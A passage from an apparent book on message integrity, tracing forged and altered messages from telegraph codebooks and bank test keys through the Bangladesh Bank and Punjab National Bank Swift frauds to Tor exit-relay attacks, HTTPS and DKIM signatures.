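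Courts in several states had taken the opposite view. Judges in Maine asked why a customer who had already paid for careful work should pay again to guard against the company's carelessness. In an Illinois case, an order to sell 100 shares had reached the broker as an order to sell 1,000. The judges called the condition "unjust, unconscionable, without consideration, and utterly void". The Supreme Court ruled that customers who paid the ordinary rate sent their messages at their own risk. Two justices dissented, but the judges in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Coggin* soon treated the rule as settled law in the federal courts.

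Primrose's lawyers had a stronger argument, which the majority largely passed over. They said that a customer can show that a message changed, but only the company knows how, where or why. Primrose was fortunate that Western Union had kept its office copies, which could be compared. The ruling dealt with ordinary mistakes. A clerk who altered a telegram on purpose would have raised a different question, because several of the earlier judgments it quotes held that no printed condition could excuse a company's fraud or wilful misconduct.

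### Sending the message back

Repetition would have cost Primrose another 58 cents, and its main benefit would have been a chance to find the mistake before Toland acted on it. If it had failed, he could have recovered little, since the company limited its liability for a repeated message to fifty times the price, or less than $90. Full cover required insurance. At the company's rate of two per cent for distances over 1,000 miles, $20,000 of cover would have cost $400, and a further clause excluded errors in cipher messages.

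The method is good at catching accidental errors. Ellis would have sent back "buy", and a clerk in Philadelphia would have compared it with "bay" on the original form. The mistake would have gone unnoticed only if a second accident had changed the *u* back to an *a* on the return journey.

A dishonest relay clerk could arrange exactly that. Suppose a clerk at Brookville changes "bay" to "buy" on the way out, then changes it back when the repetition passes through his office. The Philadelphia clerk finds that the two versions match and tells the sender that the message arrived correctly. The change would be exposed only if the repetition returned by another route or during another clerk's shift. Repetition covers the whole distance between the two end offices, but it still depends on the people in between. It also does not help when a clerk invents a telegram, because the supposed sender is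 not expecting a check.

### Codebooks that exposed mistakes

Users could also choose words that were hard to mistake for one another. Bellovin's *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension* surveys the commercial codebooks that businesses used from the 1840s, in which one code word stood for a whole phrase. Most people bought them to save money; a twenty-word transatlantic telegram cost $100 in 1866. But if a clerk garbles one letter of an ordinary sentence, the reader can usually guess the word from the words around it, whereas in a message of four code words, one wrong letter may change a whole sentence into another that makes equally good sense.

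Compilers of codebooks responded by choosing code words that were harder to confuse. In a book with a "two-letter difference", any two code words of the same length differ in at least two positions, so a clerk who gets one letter wrong cannot produce another word in the book. *Codes*, a guide for users, explains that the recipient then notices the error at once and can usually correct it.

The two-letter rule greatly reduced the number of code words a book could contain. Five letters can form 26⁵, or 11,881,376, different words. Under the rule, no two code words can share their first four letters, because they would then differ only in the fifth. A book can therefore hold at most 26⁴, or 456,976, words, one in twenty-six of the total. The *Acme Commodity and Phrase Code* of 1923 had 100,000, well below that limit. Its compiler also promised that swapping two neighbouring letters would never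 produce another word in the book.

The rule detects a single error but does not show which letter is wrong. In Bellovin's example, a recipient gets ZNBAB, which is not in the book. A chart called a mutilation table shows which middle letter goes with each possible beginning and ending. If ZN and AB are right, the middle letter must be N. But the mistake might be in the beginning or the ending instead, so the recipient looks up all five possible code words and picks the one that makes sense. Some books added an index arranged by the last letters of each word, for use when the beginning looked wrong.

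Numbers needed more protection, because an error could go unnoticed when both 1,000 and 9,000 were sensible quantities to order. The *New Standard Code* of 1929 provided for check digits, which the sender calculated from the figures and sent with them. In 1931 the meat company Swift told its staff to put prices and amounts into code even in short telegrams.

Primrose's private code had no such spacing. "Bay" and "buy" were one letter apart, and he used "bay" as a code word in a message where "buy" kept its everyday meaning. Careful compilers also avoided code words that were likely to appear in messages with their ordinary meaning. The 1901 edition of the *A B C* code used "maelstrom" and "theory" as code words but left out "purchase" and "sell". Even the best books had some code words that were easy to confuse. Bellovin lists eleven pairs in the Acme book that differed only by a swap of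 neighbouring letters, and eight pairs in *Bentley's* code, a rival, that were one letter apart.

None of this hindered a clerk who wanted to deceive. Publishers sold the popular codebooks to anyone, so he could replace the code word for "buy" with the correctly spelled code word for "sell". Some users hid the meaning by adding a secret number to each code number before sending. Most of these schemes were weak, however, and a clerk who worked one out could have forged messages as Phelippes did.

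### Test keys

Banks had the most to lose, because a telegram could tell a distant branch to pay out money. Bellovin's *Financial Cryptography in the Telegraph Era* lists bank employees and poorly paid telegraph operators among the people banks feared, and traces the banks' use of "test words" to the 1870s. The sender included a secret word that the recipient expected. Frank Miller, a California banker, published a codebook in 1882 that used a mother's maiden name in this way.

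Any clerk who has seen a fixed password once can put it in a forgery. A password that changes daily is better, but it doesn't depend on the text, so a clerk could leave it in place and change the amount. Banks solved this with the test key, a number computed from the telegram's contents and a shared secret. The two banks exchanged the secret tables in advance, by some route other than the telegraph.

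Here is a small invented example. Two banks share these numbers:

| Item | Secret number |
|---|---|
| This pair of banks | 41 |
| March | 23 |
| The 9th of the month | 36 |
| Dollars; pounds | 60; 17 |
| Five, seven or nine thousand | 72; 43; 15 |
| Four or eight hundred | 29; 58 |

On 9 March one bank wants the other to pay 5,400 dollars to a merchant named Smith. Its clerk adds the table entries that apply: 41 + 23 + 36 + 60 + 72 + 29 = 261. The telegram gives the date, the payee, the amount and the test, 261. The receiving bank works out the total from its own copy of the tables and pays if it matches the test.

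| What happens on the way | Test in the telegram | Test the recipient computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 261 | 261 | Paid correctly |
| A clerk changes 5,400 to 9,400 | 261 | 204 | Caught |
| A clerk changes dollars to pounds | 261 | 218 | Caught |
| A clerk changes Smith to Jones | 261 | 261 | Missed |
| A clerk sends the same telegram twice that day | 261 | 261 | Missed |
| A clerk changes 5,400 to 7,800 | 261 | 261 | Missed |
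| A bank employee with the tables orders 9,400 | 204 | 204 | Missed |

The money can go to the wrong payee because the payee's name is not part of the sum used to check the telegram. The banks could give each regular customer a number and add that in, though this would be slow for strangers. To catch a repeated telegram, the sender can include a serial number in the sum, which the recipient then crosses off a list.

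The change to 7,800 succeeds because 43 + 58 happens to equal 72 + 29, which a clerk without the tables would not know. If he invents a whole telegram and guesses a three-digit test, he will usually fail, although his odds are better than one in a thousand because totals tend to cluster in the middle of the range.

Simple addition has a more serious weakness. Suppose the clerk sees two genuine orders in dollars on the same day, one for 5,400 with the test 261 and one for 9,400 with the test 204. He can work out that changing a five to a nine in the thousands place lowers the test by 57, without knowing any of the secret numbers. With enough telegrams, he could alter many amounts and adjust the test to match. Banks can limit the damage by replacing the tables often, or by using a calculation in which one change affects the whole result.

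With those improvements, a test key was an end-to-end check, so a wire that passed through twenty offices was no less secure than one that passed through two. This was an advance on repetition, and it meant the bank relied less on the telegraph company's honesty. That suited the telegraph companies, which accepted little responsibility for what they delivered.

The employee in the last row has defeated the system without tampering with a telegram in transit. Anyone who can check a test key can also make one, as with Mary's cipher. If a payment is fraudulent, the key cannot show which bank created the order, because both hold the same tables. Banks could only reduce this risk through their own procedures, such as having one employee write the order and another compute the test.

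Test keys lasted well into the computer age. In the First World War, censors let registered organisations use test words despite rules against unexplained words. By 1921 the US Federal Reserve's codebook required test words alongside its own code. IBM's message-processing software later included a test-key function for telex, the telegraph's typewritten successor. ISO (1987), the international standards body, defined a version for electronic bank messages in which an algorithm combines the key with the message text to produce an authentication code.

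### Altering a telegram becomes a crime

Governments backed up these private precautions with penalties. France's 1837 law had punished unauthorised signalling, and later statutes dealt directly with altering telegrams.

California's Penal Code of 1872 made it an offence to injure another person by wilfully changing the meaning of a telegraphic message. Britain's Post Office (Protection) Act of 1884 was broader in one respect, because section 11 made it an offence to forge a telegram, or wilfully alter one without authority, even without intent to defraud. Under section 26 of the Indian Telegraph Act of 1885, a telegraph officer who wilfully hid, destroyed or altered a message faced up to three years in prison, a fine or both.

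All three laws required a deliberate act, and intent is hard to prove from the message alone. An extra dot looks the same whether an operator's hand slipped or somebody paid him to send it. Investigators would have needed office copies, as in Primrose's case, to find the right station, and then a motive or a pattern of errors that benefited someone to convict the person. The laws probably did more to discourage clerks from tampering than to help their victims, who still had to recover their money from a company protected by its printed terms. The laws would also have done little against Phelippes or Bismarck, who altered messages for their own governments.

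### Did a diverted call lead to the automatic exchange?

The telephone removed the need for a clerk to copy each message, but early callers still depended on an operator to connect the wires when they asked for a person or a number. Although she could not easily change what the two parties said, she could connect the caller to somebody else.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, is supposed to have invented the automatic telephone exchange because he was losing funerals to a rival. In the usual story, the rival's wife worked at the local switchboard and put calls for Strowger through to her husband, so Strowger designed a machine to replace her.

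Strowger's invention is well documented. He applied for a patent in 1889 and received it in 1891, and an exchange using his system opened at La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. The evidence for his motive is much weaker. Retellings disagree about whether the operator was the rival's wife or another relative, which town it happened in, and whether she diverted callers or told them his line was busy. They rarely cite a complaint, lawsuit or newspaper report from the time. The patent describes a way for subscribers to connect themselves without an operator but does not mention stolen business.

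The story that an operator diverted Strowger's calls is best treated as a plausible legend. He may well have suspected her. That would explain why an undertaker took up telephone engineering, and it is probably why the story has lasted. But his suspicion would not prove that she did it, since he could also have lost customers because of a faulty line or a dissatisfied family. An inventor also had commercial reasons to automate the switchboard, because operators needed wages and callers wanted service at night.

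Strowger's switch stopped operators from choosing where each call went. The caller sent electrical pulses down the line, and the machine moved to the matching contact regardless of who was calling or what the call was worth. Callers still had to trust the people who wired the exchange, since a technician who connected a number to the wrong line would misdirect every call to that number.

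## Why did secure bank messages still carry fraudulent orders?

From the 1970s, banks moved their payment orders off telex, with its test keys, and onto a computer network run by Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication. The network made it much harder to forge or alter a message on the way, but in two very large frauds of the 2010s the fraudulent messages came from the banks' own systems, and Swift delivered them unaltered. In February 2016 intruders inside Bangladesh's central bank used the bank's Swift connection to order payments of almost a billion dollars. Two years later Punjab National Bank, in India, reported that staff at one branch had sent guarantees over Swift without entering them in the bank's main ledger.

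### What Swift checks

Swift carries instructions rather than money. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report 2024* classes it as neither a payment system nor a settlement system, although many such systems depend on it. To pay a foreign contractor in dollars, Bangladesh Bank sends a Swift message to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which holds its dollar reserves, and the New York Fed moves the money.

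Swift gives its members digital certificates, and a member's own equipment signs outgoing messages with the matching private keys. The receiving bank can check which institution sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. Unlike a test key, a signature can also settle a dispute over which of the two banks created an order.

The sending bank is responsible for everything that happens to a message before it is signed. Bangladesh Bank ran a Swift program called Alliance Access on its own server. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Shields (2018) describes how the program sent and received messages, printed or filed a copy of each one, and entered the details in a local database. Banks commonly require one employee to create a message and another to approve it, but the software identifies those employees only by their logins.

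Inside the bank, an order still passes from the official who decides on a payment through a clerk and a terminal to the Swift software. The signature covers none of those steps, so it shows that a message came from Bangladesh Bank's system but not who was using it.

### Thirty-six orders on a Thursday night

The intruders got into Bangladesh Bank's network a year before the theft. Shields traces the break-in to e-mails that a supposed job applicant sent in January and February 2015, with a link to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the intruders had installed a backdoor, and on 29 January 2016 they reached the server that handled Swift messages. They tried at least four times to log in, once, apparently by mistake, with the name of a South American currency exchange that the same group was attacking. After that they could pass as employees authorised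 to create and send messages.

Shields attributes the theft to a group working for the North Korean government. Bangladeshi police pointed to a further weakness, a new settlement system installed in autumn 2015 that may have exposed the Swift servers. Both explanations could be right, since the e-mails would explain how the thieves first broke in and the new system how they then reached the Swift servers.

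According to Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from its lawsuit against the Philippine bank that received the money, the intruders logged in at 8.36 p.m. on Thursday 4 February. Bangladesh Bank had closed for the Friday and Saturday weekend, and New York was starting work. By 10.30 the intruders had sent the New York Fed 36 payment orders. They tried to steal $951m, which gave BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* its title.

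The New York Fed rejected 35 orders because they did not name an intermediary bank to pass on the money. The intruders learned from the rejections what was missing, added the names and tried again. Nobody at Bangladesh Bank was watching the exchange.

*The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) gives slightly different numbers, citing officials at both banks.

| | Bangladesh Bank | Bentley |
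|---|---|---|
| Orders in the first batch | 36 | 35 |
| Paid from the first batch | 1, for $20 million | None |
| Sent again | 34, because the intruders missed one | 35 |
| Paid from the second batch | 4, for $81 million | 5, for $101 million |
| Stopped from the second batch | 30 | 30 |

In both accounts, the New York Fed paid five orders and stopped thirty, though the accounts differ over when the $20 million order went through. Stopping the thirty prevented most of the loss, but the Fed did so because they had been picked out for a sanctions review, which was not designed to detect fraud. No one concluded until later that the orders might be fraudulent.

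Pan Asia Banking Corporation received a further $20 million for a payee in Sri Lanka, the "Shalika Fundation". Its staff returned the money because they noticed the misspelling and the unusual size of the payment.

The remaining four payments went to accounts in invented names at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. Somebody had opened each account with $500 in May 2015 and left it unused. The orders gave plausible reasons for the payments, such as consulting fees for a power station and work on bridges.

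A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that the New York Fed should have been suspicious. Bangladesh Bank rarely paid individuals, and the names on the four orders also appeared on some of the thirty orders that the New York Fed had stopped. Fed staff did ask Bangladesh Bank about the purpose of the payments that day and the next, but it was closed, first for the night and then for the weekend.

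The New York Fed's *Statement on Media Reports About Bangladesh* (2016) answered that the instructions had been "fully authenticated by the SWIFT messaging system". This was true and explains why the orders got as far as they did, but the question was whether a central bank would want to send $30 million to a private individual, and authentication could not settle that. The New York Fed reviewed payments mainly for money laundering and sanctioned payees. Bentley reports that the bank considered preventing unauthorised transfers to be primarily a job for its clients and Swift.

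### Hiding the orders from the bank that sent them

Bangladesh Bank should have seen the orders in its own records on Friday morning. The intruders had installed software to prevent this. A BAE Systems researcher explained to Reuters, in a report carried by Fortune (2016), that it could do four things:

- delete outgoing orders from the local database;
- intercept the incoming messages that confirmed them;
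- change the account balances shown in the logs;
- tamper with the printer that made paper copies.

Bangladesh Bank says the software disabled the printer altogether. A printed copy is normally a good safeguard because an intruder cannot erase paper remotely. But the same server fed both the database and the printer, so an intruder who controlled it could suppress both the electronic and printed records.

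The software was also supposed to delete itself on the morning of 6 February. Staff happened to shut the server down on the 5th, and the deletion instruction failed when they restarted it, which left investigators a copy to examine.

The bank then had trouble stopping the payments because it relied on the same system to send its warnings. Financial Advisor, citing a Bangladesh Bank document, reports that officials sent the New York Fed four e-mails and a fax. Two days later, with Swift working again, they sent formal requests to stop the payments. The requests to RCBC went out on Monday 8 February, a public holiday in the Philippines, and RCBC read them at 9.11 on Tuesday morning. According to the complaint, about $58 million had left the four accounts that day by 11.37.

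Most of the $81 million was still missing when the FBI filed its case in 2018. The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025) reports a confiscation order against RCBC. The New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) shows that a suit in that court was still active in April 2026.

The same group had already altered records at a Vietnamese bank in late 2015, using a method tailored to how that bank worked. An outside company ran the bank's Swift connection and stored each message as a PDF, which employees opened over a remote link. Shields describes a fake copy of their PDF reader that checked each document they opened for the fraudulent messages. If it found one, it removed the evidence before passing the document to the real reader. The outside company was meant to hold a separate record, but the bank's staff could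 see it only through a computer the intruders controlled.

### Guarantees that never reached the ledger

Nobody had to break into Punjab National Bank. The fraud concerned letters of undertaking, in which a bank promises to repay a loan that its customer takes from another bank abroad. The customers were companies belonging to the diamond dealer Nirav Modi and, in a related case, to his uncle Mehul Choksi. The case has produced criminal charges, and the account below follows the prosecution. It worked like this:

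1. One of the companies wanted foreign currency, supposedly to pay a supplier.
2. An employee at the bank's Brady House branch in Mumbai sent a Swift message to an overseas branch of another Indian bank, such as Axis Bank in Hong Kong, promising that Punjab National Bank would repay the loan.
3. The overseas branch trusted the message and paid the money into an account that Punjab National Bank held abroad.
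4. The money went on to the supplier, which in some cases was a dummy company controlled by Modi.
5. The employee made no entry in the core banking system, the bank's main ledger.

The scheme depended on the missing ledger entry. Punjab National Bank should have given such a guarantee only to a customer with an approved credit limit or a cash deposit for the full amount, and these companies had neither. An entry would have exposed that, but without one the bank's central records showed no guarantee and therefore no risk.

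The fraud came to light after Gokulnath Shetty, the deputy manager accused of issuing the guarantees, retired in 2017. BOOM reports that when the companies asked for a new guarantee, the bank demanded a full cash deposit. The companies replied that they had never had to provide one before. The bank looked for the earlier guarantees and found no record of them.

At first the bank reported eight guarantees from February 2017, worth $44 million. Two weeks later it reported 150. *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai, 2025) gives the investigators' final count as 1,214 guarantees between 2011 and 2017, worth about $3.73 billion in total. That is the amount the branch guaranteed over six years, not the amount the bank lost. The International Chamber of Commerce put the fraud at $2 billion. Somebody must have repaid most of the early loans on time, because an unpaid lender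 would have asked the bank's head office about the guarantee, and the head office didn't know it existed.

The bank's rules for approving messages gave little protection. Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level Swift password without permission and shared it with employees and directors of Modi's companies, according to the Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018). If so, the customer could have given an approval that was meant to come from a second bank employee.

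The companies' books did not reveal the fraud either. The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* reports that three of Choksi's companies had left 142 guarantees out of their accounts. An auditor who compared those accounts with the bank's ledger would have found no discrepancy, because the guarantees were missing from both.

### Warnings, and a false answer

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which regulates the country's banks, had warned about this kind of fraud eighteen months earlier. On 3 August 2016 it told banks to audit their Swift systems. A week later it described a similar fraud at another state-owned bank and advised banks to consider linking Swift to the core banking system, with a third level of approval for large transactions.

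Punjab National Bank discussed the first warning letter within days, but its IT department decided to postpone the link and build it as part of a software upgrade, and the chief executive approved the delay. The eight guarantees that began the case date from six months after that letter.

In October 2016 the RBI asked how the bank controlled its Swift messages. A general manager replied that staff sent them only after recording them in the ledger, that no financial message could go out without a ledger entry, and that branches were reconciling the messages with the ledger. The Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai found the reply false. The auditors assigned to the branch had also reported nothing wrong.

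The judge was deciding whether an executive director, K. V. Brahmaji Rao, should stand trial for failing to act on the RBI's warnings. Prosecutors argued that deliberately failing to fix a known weakness could itself be a crime. The judge dismissed the charges because Rao had gained nothing, another director ran the IT department, and the fraud had happened at only one of about 7,000 branches. He said the auditors had the duty to report the missing entries.

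### Which checks would have caught the fraud?

The intruders at Bangladesh Bank erased records that the system had made, while the branch staff in Mumbai never made the record. In both cases, the receiving bank held an authentic order that the sending bank had not authorised, and the people who sent it also controlled the record that should have exposed it. Some of the usual controls work much better against this than others.

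| Control | Bangladesh Bank | Punjab National Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees must approve each message | Fails if the intruder has both logins | Fails if one person has both passwords |
| Swift sends only messages generated from a ledger entry | The intruder also has to get a false entry into the ledger | Staff have to record the guarantee, which exposes the missing credit limit |
| Staff compare the local Swift records with the ledger every day | Fails, because the intruder has deleted the records | Works if the person comparing them is outside the scheme |
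| Staff compare the ledger with a statement obtained separately from the other bank | Reveals the payments, but after the money has gone | Reveals loans arriving that the ledger does not explain |
| The receiving bank telephones before it acts on an unusual order | Works if it calls a known number and waits for an answer | Works only if it reaches somebody outside the branch |

Two-person approval helps against a single dishonest clerk if the two approvals are independent. If one employee knows the other's password, that employee can give both approvals, and the log will still show two names. An intruder can also capture a password typed on a computer they control, so the second employee needs a separate device that shows the payee and the amount.

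The most dependable entry in the table is the other bank's statement, because neither Shetty nor the intruders could edit the books of the New York Fed or a lender in Hong Kong. The statement has to arrive by a route that the suspect system does not control. Bangladesh Bank's intruders intercepted the confirmations returned over Swift, so these could not replace the statement. A bank also has to compare the statement with its own records quickly, because the Philippine accounts were almost empty five days after the theft.

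In 2018, after the Punjab National Bank fraud became public, the RBI made its earlier advice mandatory and set deadlines for banks to link Swift to their core banking systems. The link closes the gap that the branch had used, as long as the bank also prevents staff from typing messages directly into Swift. It does not help if somebody enters a fictitious loan in the ledger with the right approvals, because the software will generate a message that matches the ledger.

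Financial Advisor reports that the New York Fed insisted on a new security protocol with Bangladesh Bank within two weeks of the theft. The protocol added several levels of authentication for payments.

### Swift's Customer Security Programme

Swift maintained that the attackers had not touched its network. It issued an update to help banks spot inconsistencies in their local databases (SiliconANGLE, 2016). PYMNTS reported that Swift also warned members of several recent cases in which insiders or outside attackers had sent messages from banks' own back offices and workstations. Since the weakness lay in the banks, Swift began to set rules for them through its Customer Security Programme.

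Swift's *Understand Controls* groups the rules under three aims. Banks have to secure their Swift systems by separating them from the internet and the rest of the office network. They have to limit access, protect passwords and divide powers between employees. They also have to detect unusual activity in their systems or transaction records, and plan how to respond. Some controls are mandatory and others advisory, and Swift usually makes new controls advisory at first to give banks time to prepare. Which controls apply to a bank depends on how it connects to Swift's network.

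The 2026 version of Swift's security controls framework has 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones, according to Deloitte. Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024* lists protection of the data that passes between a bank's back office and its Swift system as advisory, while BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* reports that the first phase of this protection is now mandatory. Swift thus began requiring it for the steps before the signature ten years after the Bangladesh theft. The control protects an order on its way from the back office, but it does not stop an employee from entering a false order there.

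Every bank must declare each year, between July and December, how far it complies with the mandatory controls. Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* requires an independent assessment to support the declaration. Swift may order an outside assessment of a particular bank, and it may report banks to their supervisors if they fail to declare, do not comply or skip the assessment.

Banks still largely report on themselves, however, because the independent assessor may be a bank's own internal auditor, as long as that person is separate from the team responsible for the Swift system. Punjab National Bank shows how self-reporting can fail. Its October 2016 answer to the RBI was effectively a self-declaration and was false on the crucial point, and the auditors at the branch had raised no alarm. The Bangladesh intruders needed only one night, and a yearly declaration gives little assurance about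 the rest of the year.

Self-declaration is still better than nothing. A manager who must sign a specific statement, backed by an assessor's report, takes a greater personal risk by lying than one who is never asked. Supervisors can also see which banks have not complied and concentrate on them. Swift's power to order an outside assessment is probably the strongest part of the scheme, but its value depends on how often Swift uses it and whether Swift chooses banks that look compliant on paper.

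It is much harder to say whether the programme has reduced losses. Swift's guidance for banks sets out controls and deadlines but gives no figures for fraud. Shields lists attacks on banks by the same group every year from 2015 to 2018, so the attacks continued after the programme began. The attempted thefts total well over $1 billion, of which the Bangladesh attempt accounts for $951 million. Losses are so uneven that a few quiet years could mean either that the controls were working or just that no attempt on that scale had succeeded. A fairer test would compare how often intruders who reached a bank's Swift system got money out before and after the controls were introduced. For that, banks would have to report failed attacks as well as successful ones.

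## How did the internet limit what relays can change?

Swift sets security rules for every bank on its network. Nobody has that power over the internet, where a web page or an e-mail may pass through machines that neither the sender nor the recipient chose. Engineers therefore looked for checks that would work even if the relays were faulty or malicious. They have largely succeeded for web pages, but e-mail has been harder because many relay operators have good reasons to edit the messages they carry.

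### The gateway that swapped bytes

In 1984, Saltzer and colleagues described a faulty gateway, one of the machines that joined M.I.T.'s local networks, that slowly corrupted files. Programmers knew that every link between gateways had its own checksum, so they assumed that files would arrive intact. But the faulty gateway had begun to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from one part of its memory to another.

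At that rate, a file of 100,000 bytes had roughly a 10 per cent chance of damage on each trip and a 63 per cent chance over ten trips. The source files of an operating system went through the gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. The checksums did not detect the damage, because each link had delivered exactly what the gateway gave it. The owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

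Saltzer and colleagues argued that a check works "completely and correctly" only with the help of the programs at the two ends. They applied this end-to-end argument to delivery receipts as well as files. The ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, confirmed each message it delivered, but these confirmations were of little use to senders, who wanted to know whether the recipient had acted on the message. Encryption by the network had a further drawback, because users would have to trust the network with the keys.

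"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" presents checking at the endpoints as a guideline rather than an absolute rule. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file split into 100 messages arrives complete only 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 500 messages less than 1 per cent. A program that checked only at the end would keep starting again, so checks on each link are still useful. The right check also depends on who the endpoints are. Two people on a telephone call can cope with a burst of noise because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. Somebody playing back a recorded message can't ask, so accuracy in transit matters more.

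The file-copying example also assumes that the recipient should receive exactly what the sender sent. That is right for source code and most web pages, but wrong for much e-mail.

### Web pages that changed on the way

For years most web pages travelled over HTTP, which has no integrity check, and people commonly assumed that the pages arrived unaltered. In 2008 Reis, Gribble and colleagues tested that assumption in *Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires*. They set up a web page containing a script, the "tripwire", that detected whether the page had changed between their server and the visitor's browser. If it had, the script recorded the change and notified the visitor.

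About 500 of the 50,000 visitors, or 1 per cent, received an altered page. The University of Washington's *In-Flight Web Page Modifications* attributes 70 per cent of the changes to programs on the visitors' own computers, such as pop-up blockers that inserted code into every page. Internet providers and company firewalls made many of the other changes, and some relays inserted advertisements. Several kinds of change introduced bugs or security holes into pages that had been safe.

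So most of the tampering came from relays that users had probably installed themselves, and few of those users can have expected a pop-up blocker to make a page less secure. The 1 per cent figure covers visitors to one research page, who were not a random sample of web users. It may be too low even for them, because a determined attacker could have removed the tripwire script from the page, although the script was useful for catching careless relays. Reis (2007) offered it to other publishers in *Toolkit for detecting ISP modifications to web pages*, after reports that the Canadian provider Rogers was modifying Google's home page.

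### Thieves at the exit

The Tor network hides its users' locations by sending their traffic through three volunteer-run relays in turn. The last one, the exit relay, connects to the website and can read or change anything the user has not encrypted.

nusenu (2020), in *How Malicious Tor Relays are Exploiting Users in 2020 (Part I)*, found that a single group had been attacking users from more than 23 per cent of the network's exit capacity. The Blancs had to bribe a telegraph operator, but this group could simply offer its own relays. Tor chooses exits roughly in proportion to their capacity, so somebody whose traffic left through ten independently chosen exits had about a 93 per cent chance of using the group's relays at least once (1 − 0.77^10).

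Most of those users probably came to no harm, since the group was after cryptocurrency. According to Security Affairs' *Threat actors added thousands of Tor exit nodes*, the group targeted people visiting services that mix users' coins to hide the coins' origin. Its exit relays downgraded the connection from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP, then replaced the wallet address on the page with one of the group's own, so a user who copied it would pay the thieves.

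Removing the relays did not end the problem. In a mailing-list thread about the report, Roger Dingledine (2020) of the Tor Project wrote that the project had removed them in mid-June and knew of no others attacking users. nusenu suspected that the group still had more than 10 per cent of exit capacity on 8 August. The Record's *Thousands of Tor exit nodes attacked cryptocurrency users over the past year* (2021) reports that the group later added so many relays at once that the number of exits jumped from about 1,500 to more than 2,500, and people noticed within a day. The project took down over 1,000 servers, but in May 2021 nusenu estimated that the group still had 4 to 6 per cent of exit capacity. By then the group also seemed to be altering downloads, though nobody had established which ones or how.

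### Making HTTPS the default

With HTTPS, the browser and the website encrypt their traffic and detect any change to it. The website also presents a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that a particular key belongs to that site. An exit relay can still block the connection, but it cannot change a wallet address on the page without the browser detecting it.

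The thieves at the exit exploited the moment before encryption began. When a user typed an address without "https", the browser often sent its first request over plain HTTP, and the site replied with a redirect to HTTPS. A relay could intercept that redirect and keep the user on the unencrypted version. A site can guard against this with HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), a rule that makes the browser use only HTTPS from then on. The browser has to receive the rule safely once, so browsers also come with a built-in "preload" list of sites whose operators have requested HTTPS from the first visit.

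Many sites never joined the list. In the same thread about Tor, Matt (2020) found that neither Wells Fargo nor Bank of America, two large American banks, was on it. Few of their customers would have known, because a browser gives little sign of whether a site is on the list.

Browser makers later stopped relying on each site to opt in. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Google's Chrome would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. Google (2025) explained that an attacker can hijack an unprotected link and make the browser load whatever the attacker chooses. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) reported in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* on 21 October that the warning now covered all users by default. Earlier that year, Chrome had introduced it for people who had turned on enhanced protection.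 Users can still click through the warning, so a relay's chance to tamper now depends on whether they ignore it.

A relay could also deceive the browser with a false certificate. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued themselves one for Google's domains, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. False certificates are now much harder to hide because authorities submit new certificates to public logs, which are structured so that any attempt to remove an entry later can be detected. Chrome and other major browsers reject certificates from public authorities unless they come with proof of logging. The real owner of a domain can discover a false certificate if somebody monitors the logs, but logging cannot prevent it from being issued.

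These protections also depend on the authorities' private keys, since anyone who worked one out could issue a certificate for any site. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, as part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Sites that still rely on such a key after that date will trigger a full-page warning.

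### Relays with permission to decrypt

HTTPS protects traffic between the two machines that hold the keys, and one of those machines may be a relay. Many companies add their own certificate authority to employees' computers so that a security gateway can decrypt each connection, scan it for viruses or leaked documents, and encrypt it again. Large websites often give a content delivery network, a company with servers close to visitors, the keys to answer on their behalf. Services that pass requests on to AI models can similarly decrypt the requests they relay.

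In all of these cases the browser shows a normal secure connection, but the relay can read the traffic, change it or forge a reply. As with the M.I.T. gateway, data is checked reliably on either side of the relay but not inside it. Certificate logs are little help, because the delivery network's certificate is genuine and browsers do not require certificates from a company's private authority to appear in a public log. Programs like the pop-up blockers of 2008 can gain the same access if users let them install a certificate.

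A signature on the content itself still reveals tampering. If a software company signs its updates and the user's computer already has the company's public key, a gateway can block an update but cannot alter it unnoticed. Ordinary web pages are rarely signed this way. Most e-mail is, but the signature often fails verification for reasons other than tampering.

### Why a footer breaks an e-mail signature

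DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is the standard signature on e-mail. The sender's mail provider usually adds it and the recipient's provider usually checks it, so it works end to end between organisations rather than between people.

For example, Anna might write a two-line message to her choir's mailing list to say that rehearsal is on Tuesday and everyone should bring a pencil.

1. Her provider's server runs the text through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint. A change of one letter would produce a completely different fingerprint.
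2. The server puts the fingerprint in a new header line, along with the provider's domain and a list of the other header lines it wants to protect, such as From and Subject.
3. It signs all of this with its private key.
4. The receiving server finds the matching public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. It checks the signature, then computes the fingerprint of the text it received and compares the two.

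A DKIM signature identifies the domain that signed the message, which may not be the author's. In April 2026 Schorsch (2026) posted a message from a Gmail address to the IETF's DKIM mailing list. A signature on the delivered copy names ietf.org and covers the text and seven header lines, including From, Subject and Date. It shows that the IETF's server signed that version, but not what the message said when it left Gmail.

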